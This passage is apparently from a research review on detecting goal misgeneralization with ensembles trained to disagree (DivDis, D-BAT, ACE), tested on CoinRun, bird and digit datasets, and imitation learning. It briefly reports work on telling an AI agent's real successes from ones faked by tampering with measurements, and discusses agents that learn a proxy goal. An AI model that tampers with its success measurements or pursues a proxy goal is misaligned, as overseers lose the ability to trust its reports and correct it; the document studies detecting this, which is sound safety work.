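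These results concern one policy's own uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues did not train an ensemble or measure disagreement, so their results don't show that an ensemble would ask too late, but they do suggest how it might. If none of the members represents the coin, they can't disagree about it, but they may well disagree at the wall, where none of them has had much training. The ensemble would then give the same late warning as the single agent.

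Even if one member responded to the coin, there would be little time for a warning in CoinRun. A member that pursues the coin and one that just heads right make much the same moves until the coin is close, because both start at the left. In a maze, members with different targets have to take different turns at some junction before they reach either target.

### Ensembles that predict accidents

An earlier experiment used ensembles in CoinRun, but for a different kind of failure. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of levels and counted catastrophes on new ones. Averaging the members of an ensemble and using a classifier to block dangerous actions significantly reduced catastrophes in a simple grid world, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun.

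In CoinRun, the ensemble's uncertainty still helped predict whether a catastrophe would happen within a few steps, and so whether to call a person. An ensemble can therefore work as an alarm even when combining its members doesn't produce a safer policy. This is some of the best evidence that a warning can come in time. But these failures were accidents that the members hadn't learned to avoid. If the members had all learned to run past the coin, they would show little uncertainty on a level where the coin had been moved.

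### Imitators that learn the wrong cause

A policy trained without reward can make a related mistake. Suppose a plant operator opens a relief valve when the pressure rises and leaves it open for several minutes. A lamp on the control panel is lit while the valve is open. A policy trained to imitate the operator can match almost all the recorded actions by keeping the valve open when the lamp is lit and closed when it is dark. If this policy ran the plant, it would never open the valve, because the lamp would never light. If the designers had hidden the lamp, the policy would have had to learn from the pressure gauge.

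de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this kind of error in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving. It can make an imitator perform worse when it has more information. An ensemble is unlikely to help if every member has access to the lamp. The lamp predicts the operator's actions well in every bootstrap sample, so all five members may rely on it, and they would then agree to leave the valve shut as the pressure rose.

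De Haan and colleagues propose testing the possible causes, either by letting the policy act or by asking the expert about particular situations. In the plant, the designers could ask the operator what they would do if the pressure were high and the lamp were dark. One answer would rule out the lamp as the cause. An ensemble could help find that question if the designers made some members rely on the lamp and others on the gauge, because the two groups would disagree in that situation.

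*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a later method that does without an expert. The method varies the system's starting state to identify misleading inputs, then hides them from the imitator. In two simulated control tasks, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. The method works only where the designers can choose how the system starts, which is easier in a simulator than in a working plant.

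### The missing experiment

A direct test would need several policies trained separately for the same task, and situations in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different actions. Trinh and colleagues had such situations but only one weak agent. Kenton and colleagues had ensembles but studied accidents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had hundreds of agents with different goals but did not group them into ensembles or measure disagreement at each step. A brief search found no experiment that combines these elements, though one may exist.

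In CoinRun, it could go as follows:

1. Train 100 agents on the original levels, changing only the seed, and count how many go for the coin after it moves. This estimates $q$, the chance that a single run learns the wrong goal.
2. Form many random ensembles of five. Let one member play levels with a moved coin, and record how much all five disagree at every step.
3. Repeat this on the same levels with the coin in its usual place. Agents that all run right may still disagree about when to jump, and the researchers need to know how much of the disagreement has nothing to do with the coin.
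4. Let the ensemble ask for help when its disagreement is high. Compare its score with those of random requests and a single agent's uncertainty at the same request rate, and record how many requests came before the agent passed the coin.

Training many agents takes a moderate amount of computing. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours of computing to train each agent, so 100 agents would take about 3,000 hours. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, 100 agents would take less than 70 hours.

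One of the environments built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would let researchers vary $q$. A mouse earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is on a dish during training but can be elsewhere in the test. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, one marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. The extra copies make ordinary training more likely to produce an agent that goes to the dish. With only one grid for each object, and no training levels that separate them, neither has an advantage, so runs should favour the dish about as often as the cheese. Adding dish grids one at a time would show how quickly disagreement disappears as more runs learn the wrong goal.

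Such an experiment could also show why an ensemble fails. If nearly every member ran past the coin, a better measure of disagreement would not help, and the designers would have to train the members differently. If many members went for the coin but disagreement rose only at the wall, the ensemble would have enough variety, and the problem would more likely be how the system measures disagreement or chooses which member plays.

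## Training the members to disagree

If separate training runs keep producing the same goal, designers can train the members of an ensemble to differ. Each member still has to do well on the original data, but training also penalizes members for agreeing in a new setting. The designers need examples from that setting, but they don't need to know the right answers there. For members $f_1, \dots, f_K$, training minimizes

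$$\sum_i \text{Error}(f_i \text{ on labelled data}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i<j} \text{Agreement}(f_i, f_j \text{ on unlabelled data})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily agreement counts. The first part rules out members that are bad at the task, and the second pushes members towards different rules where the labelled data allow more than one. Researchers have mostly tried this on classifiers, which sort images or text into categories, so there is little evidence about agents.

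Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could get every training picture right by looking at either the animal or the background. Pictures of cows in the desert would separate the two rules even without labels, because a member that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background would give different answers.

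### Two ways to penalize agreement

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, trains one network with several heads. It penalizes the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's:

$$I(f_1, f_2) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y_1, y_2) \,\|\, p(y_1)\,p(y_2)\big)$$

Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures. Two heads that classify by background always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 1 bit, because each answer still determines the other. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, they agree half the time and their mutual information is 0.

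D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. For each unlabelled picture, the second then incurs a penalty of

$$-\ln\big(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel}) + p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\big)$$

The penalty is 3.9 if both networks are 99% sure that the picture shows a cow, and 0.02 if one is 99% sure of a cow and the other is 99% sure of a camel.

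Both methods can find rules that ordinary training misses. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which every waterbird was on water and every land bird was on land. They then tested all four combinations of bird and background. On the combination where each did worst, the better of two DivDis heads was 82.4% accurate and an ordinary ensemble of two was 34.8% accurate. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ.

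Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, where ordinary networks rely on the digit. They also tested it on digits joined to pictures of clothes, and on tumour detection in tissue from a new hospital. In the first two tests, the digit no longer matched the answer and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of one ordinary network and of the better D-BAT member.

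| | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test setting | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothes | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

For the vehicles, the other unlabelled images paired digits with frogs, cats and other subjects, with no cars or trucks. Most of the benefit disappeared, so the method's success depends heavily on which unlabelled examples the designers have.

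### Disagreeing only some of the time

Each penalty contains an assumption about how often the two rules conflict. If only 10% of the unlabelled pictures show an animal against an unusual background, a perfect animal head and a perfect background head match on 90% of the pictures and have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so DivDis would push them away from the correct rules. D-BAT would too, because it favours disagreement on every picture.

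In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found experimentally that D-BAT worked best when the two rules always conflicted on the unlabelled data, and DivDis when they conflicted half the time. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when the conflict rate moved away from the one at which a method worked best.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that requires disagreement on only some of the inputs. The designers set a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules should conflict. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10%, one version of ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) finds the 100 pictures on which two heads are already closest to disagreeing, trains the heads to disagree confidently on those, and leaves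 the other 900 alone. Small chance differences between the heads can then grow into different rules. The correct pair of rules incurs no penalty, provided that real conflicts are at least as common as the designers assumed.

In tests on six datasets, a minimum of 10% worked best when 10% of the inputs were conflicts. A minimum of 50% worked best when at least half the inputs were conflicts, but poorly when fewer were. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many values and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. They admit that their cutoff for "noticeably" is ad hoc, and they chose it knowing the right answers.

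The heads often learned rules that people would recognize. In a version of the bird test where some training pictures broke the pattern, one ACE head identified the bird in 92.8% of pictures and the other identified the background in 90.7%. The figures for DivDis were 91.0% and 72.9%.

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a problem closer to AI oversight. A model learns to predict whether measurements will show that an AI agent succeeded, but on harder tasks the agent may tamper with the measurements. The aim is to distinguish real successes from faked ones. On one of two datasets, ACE came within a percentage point of the best method on the standard score, and on the other it clearly beat the simpler baselines. The best method on both datasets relied on contradictions between measurements. ACE didn't, so it might still work against an agent that tampers with every measurement consistently.

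### One member for the coin and one for the wall

Suppose designers want to apply the idea to CoinRun. They have the original levels with rewards, and 1,000 recorded frames without rewards from levels where the coin has been moved. In 900 of these frames the coin is still ahead, so a member that heads for the coin and a member that heads for the wall would both go right. In the other 100 the agent has just passed the coin, so the first member would turn back and the second would keep going.

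The three methods would treat these frames very differently:

- DivDis could accept two members that both run right in every frame. A choice that never varies carries no information, so their mutual information is zero.
- D-BAT would favour a second member that goes left in all 1,000 frames, even when the coin is ahead. An ensemble containing that member would ask for help at every step.
- ACE, with a minimum of 10%, would ask for disagreement in only 100 frames. The right 100 would be those where the agent has passed the coin, but ACE would find them only if the members already differed slightly there.

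If ACE succeeded, the ensemble would let the agent run until it passed the coin. The members would then disagree, and the system would stop and ask a person, who could turn the agent back while it was still only a few steps past the coin.

The original levels can't produce this result, because both members should make the same moves throughout them. A penalty for agreeing there would make one member play worse, or make the members differ about something irrelevant, such as when to jump. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* reports the same problem for classifiers, where methods that directly reward different predictions on training data trade accuracy for diversity.

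Aligned AI, the company where several of ACE's developers work, has applied ACE to CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues describe how the agent first trained on the original levels, then continued to learn, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. According to the company, the agent finds two reward functions that fit its training, one for going right and one for getting the coin. It can then pursue both, which the company calls the prudent policy, or show a person one picture for each reward function and ask which deserves the high reward.

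The prudent agent's lead over the script that moved right and jumped at random was twice the ordinary agent's, and the lead of the agent that got one answer from a person was more than four times the ordinary agent's. If the ordinary agent's lead was the 3.63 percentage points in Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the prudent agent got the coin in about 63% of levels, and the agent that got one answer from a person got it in at least 70%.

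When the company announced the result, it also described a classifier trained on smiling faces with a red bar and frowning faces with a blue bar. ACE separated the expression from the colour. One reader asked how this could work without a lot of pretraining or knowledge of the subject, and how anyone could know that those were the two features to choose between. The doubt is reasonable because two sets of pictures can differ in many ways. The 2025 paper also sets out the method only for yes-or-no classifiers.

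Another reader argued that any AI able to do science would notice both possible goals by itself and then run a test or ask a person. The reader thought an AI too limited to do this would usually not be very dangerous. But a policy that already pursues the wall would need some reason to act on what the designers meant, even after noticing that they might have meant the coin.

### Choosing a goal is a different job

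Asking a person which reward is right does more than make the system cautious about its actions. The person has to recognize the intended goal from the pictures, and the system then acts on that goal by itself. DivDis has a similar second stage, which asks for labels for the inputs the heads disagree on most and keeps the head that gets the most right. For the digits and vehicles, one label was enough. In the bird test, DivDis with four labels beat two other methods that used 128.

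Disagreement between heads trained to differ is a good way to choose which inputs to label. A single model's uncertainty can be a poor guide, because a model that has learned a misleading feature can be confident and wrong about exactly the inputs that would expose the mistake. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this problem with a toy example.

A designer who wants only action-level caution would keep every member instead of choosing one, and ask for help whenever they disagree. This takes more of people's time, but it continues to protect against conflicts that the first few questions didn't reveal. Unlike choosing a member, it can also work when none has learned the intended goal, as long as at least one disagrees with the others when help is needed.

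### Cheaper ways to get different members

Designers could instead vary the training data. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went for coins anywhere. This agent and one trained on the original levels should therefore disagree after passing a moved coin. But designers who knew to vary the coin's position would do better to train every member of the ensemble that way. Less targeted changes may achieve little, as with the house-price models that each lacked a different input.

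Changing the architecture can also change which rule a network prefers. Benoit and colleagues built a set of photographs in which two wrong rules fitted the training data, one suited to a simple fully connected network and the other to a ResNet, a common image network. D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. Changing only the unlabelled photographs moved these figures to 55.4% and 77.0%. Mixing the two architectures might therefore produce members with different rules, though the researchers didn't test a mixed ensemble. Comparisons of image models have found mixed evidence that different architectures make different errors.

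Varying the training settings had little effect on disagreement in one large test. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, counted how many different answers five members gave to each photograph. On slightly corrupted photographs, the average was 1.09 with different seeds alone and 1.11 with different settings as well. On photographs of unfamiliar subjects, it rose from 1.23 to 1.33. These members shared a frozen pretrained network and trained only its last two layers, so fully separate networks might differ more.

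Customers can easily use models from different developers if they can buy access to several. However, language models from different developers share many errors. None of these measurements show how often members trained in different ways learn different goals.

### Too many alarms

Rubinstein and colleagues also trained ensemble members to disagree, and their result shows that this training can go too far. They had no separate unlabelled data, so they rewarded disagreement on training photographs that were hard for the ensemble. In the version that best detected corrupted photographs, the five members gave an average of 5.00 different answers, even on ordinary photographs. When all five answers differ, at most one can be right. A system that asked for help whenever its members disagreed would have asked about practically every photograph.

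A more detailed score still separated corrupted photographs from ordinary ones, because the members spread their probabilities more widely when a photograph was corrupted. Another version, which was best at detecting unfamiliar subjects, averaged 1.36 answers on ordinary photographs and more than 4 on two sets of unfamiliar ones. So constant alarms aren't inevitable, but the researchers picked each version by how well it detected the kind of change they were testing, which a designer can't do without knowing what will change.

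Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over an agent's many steps. If two CoinRun members disagreed in 5% of ordinary frames, a 200-step run with the coin in its usual place would produce about ten requests for help.

Members can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the goal. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may learn to differ on irrelevant features as long as they do well on the labelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar shortcut, in which a member learns to tell new data from old instead of learning a different rule for the task. In CoinRun, this could produce a member that plays normally when the coin is against the wall and stands still when it isn't. That member would raise an alarm on every level with a moved coin, even while the agent was heading straight for it, so the alarm would indicate only that something had changed. Detecting a change can still be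 useful, and *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) deliberately trains classifiers to disagree on possibly shifted inputs.

### When the right goal is missing

Members can be very different from one another and all be wrong. Benoit and colleagues prove that for $n$ unlabelled inputs with yes-or-no answers, there are $2n - 1$ rules such that any two disagree on at least half of the inputs, yet none is right on more than half. With 1,000 inputs, a designer could have 1,999 diverse members, none of them better than guessing. Neural networks don't learn sets of rules this contrived, but the result means that diversity alone isn't enough and training also has to favour the intended rule.

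Adding members didn't help in practice either. In the bird test, Benoit and colleagues increased the number of D-BAT members from two to five, and the best member's accuracy on the worst combination stayed at 57.1%. For DivDis it stayed between 48% and 52%. These figures are for the second-best network they tried with each method. The choice of network mattered more than the number of members, since using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points across the bird test and a test on household objects.

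Sharing a frozen network can also make the right goal impossible to learn, because the heads can't use a feature that the network has discarded. Trinh and colleagues' agent may have discarded the coin in this way. D-BAT avoids this problem by training separate networks, and DivDis can adjust its shared network during training, but both take more compute than adding heads to a network that is already trained.

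The hardest requirement to meet is a sample of the new setting. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the second D-BAT member learns the feature that the first one ignored. The proof relies on unlabelled examples in which the two features predict different labels. For CoinRun, these would be levels where the coin and the wall are in different places.

Some newer methods create their own unfamiliar inputs. Anumasa and colleagues blur about 30% of the training images and train the heads to disagree on those. On two test sets, three networks with five heads each then detected unfamiliar satellite images at least as well as five separate networks, with about 38% fewer weights. But a blurred CoinRun level still has the coin next to the wall, so a member that seeks the coin and one that seeks the wall would still agree. To separate them, the designers need levels where the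 coin is somewhere else, which they can either make or collect. If they wait to collect such levels until the agent is in use, the ensemble may give no warning the first time the coin is somewhere new.
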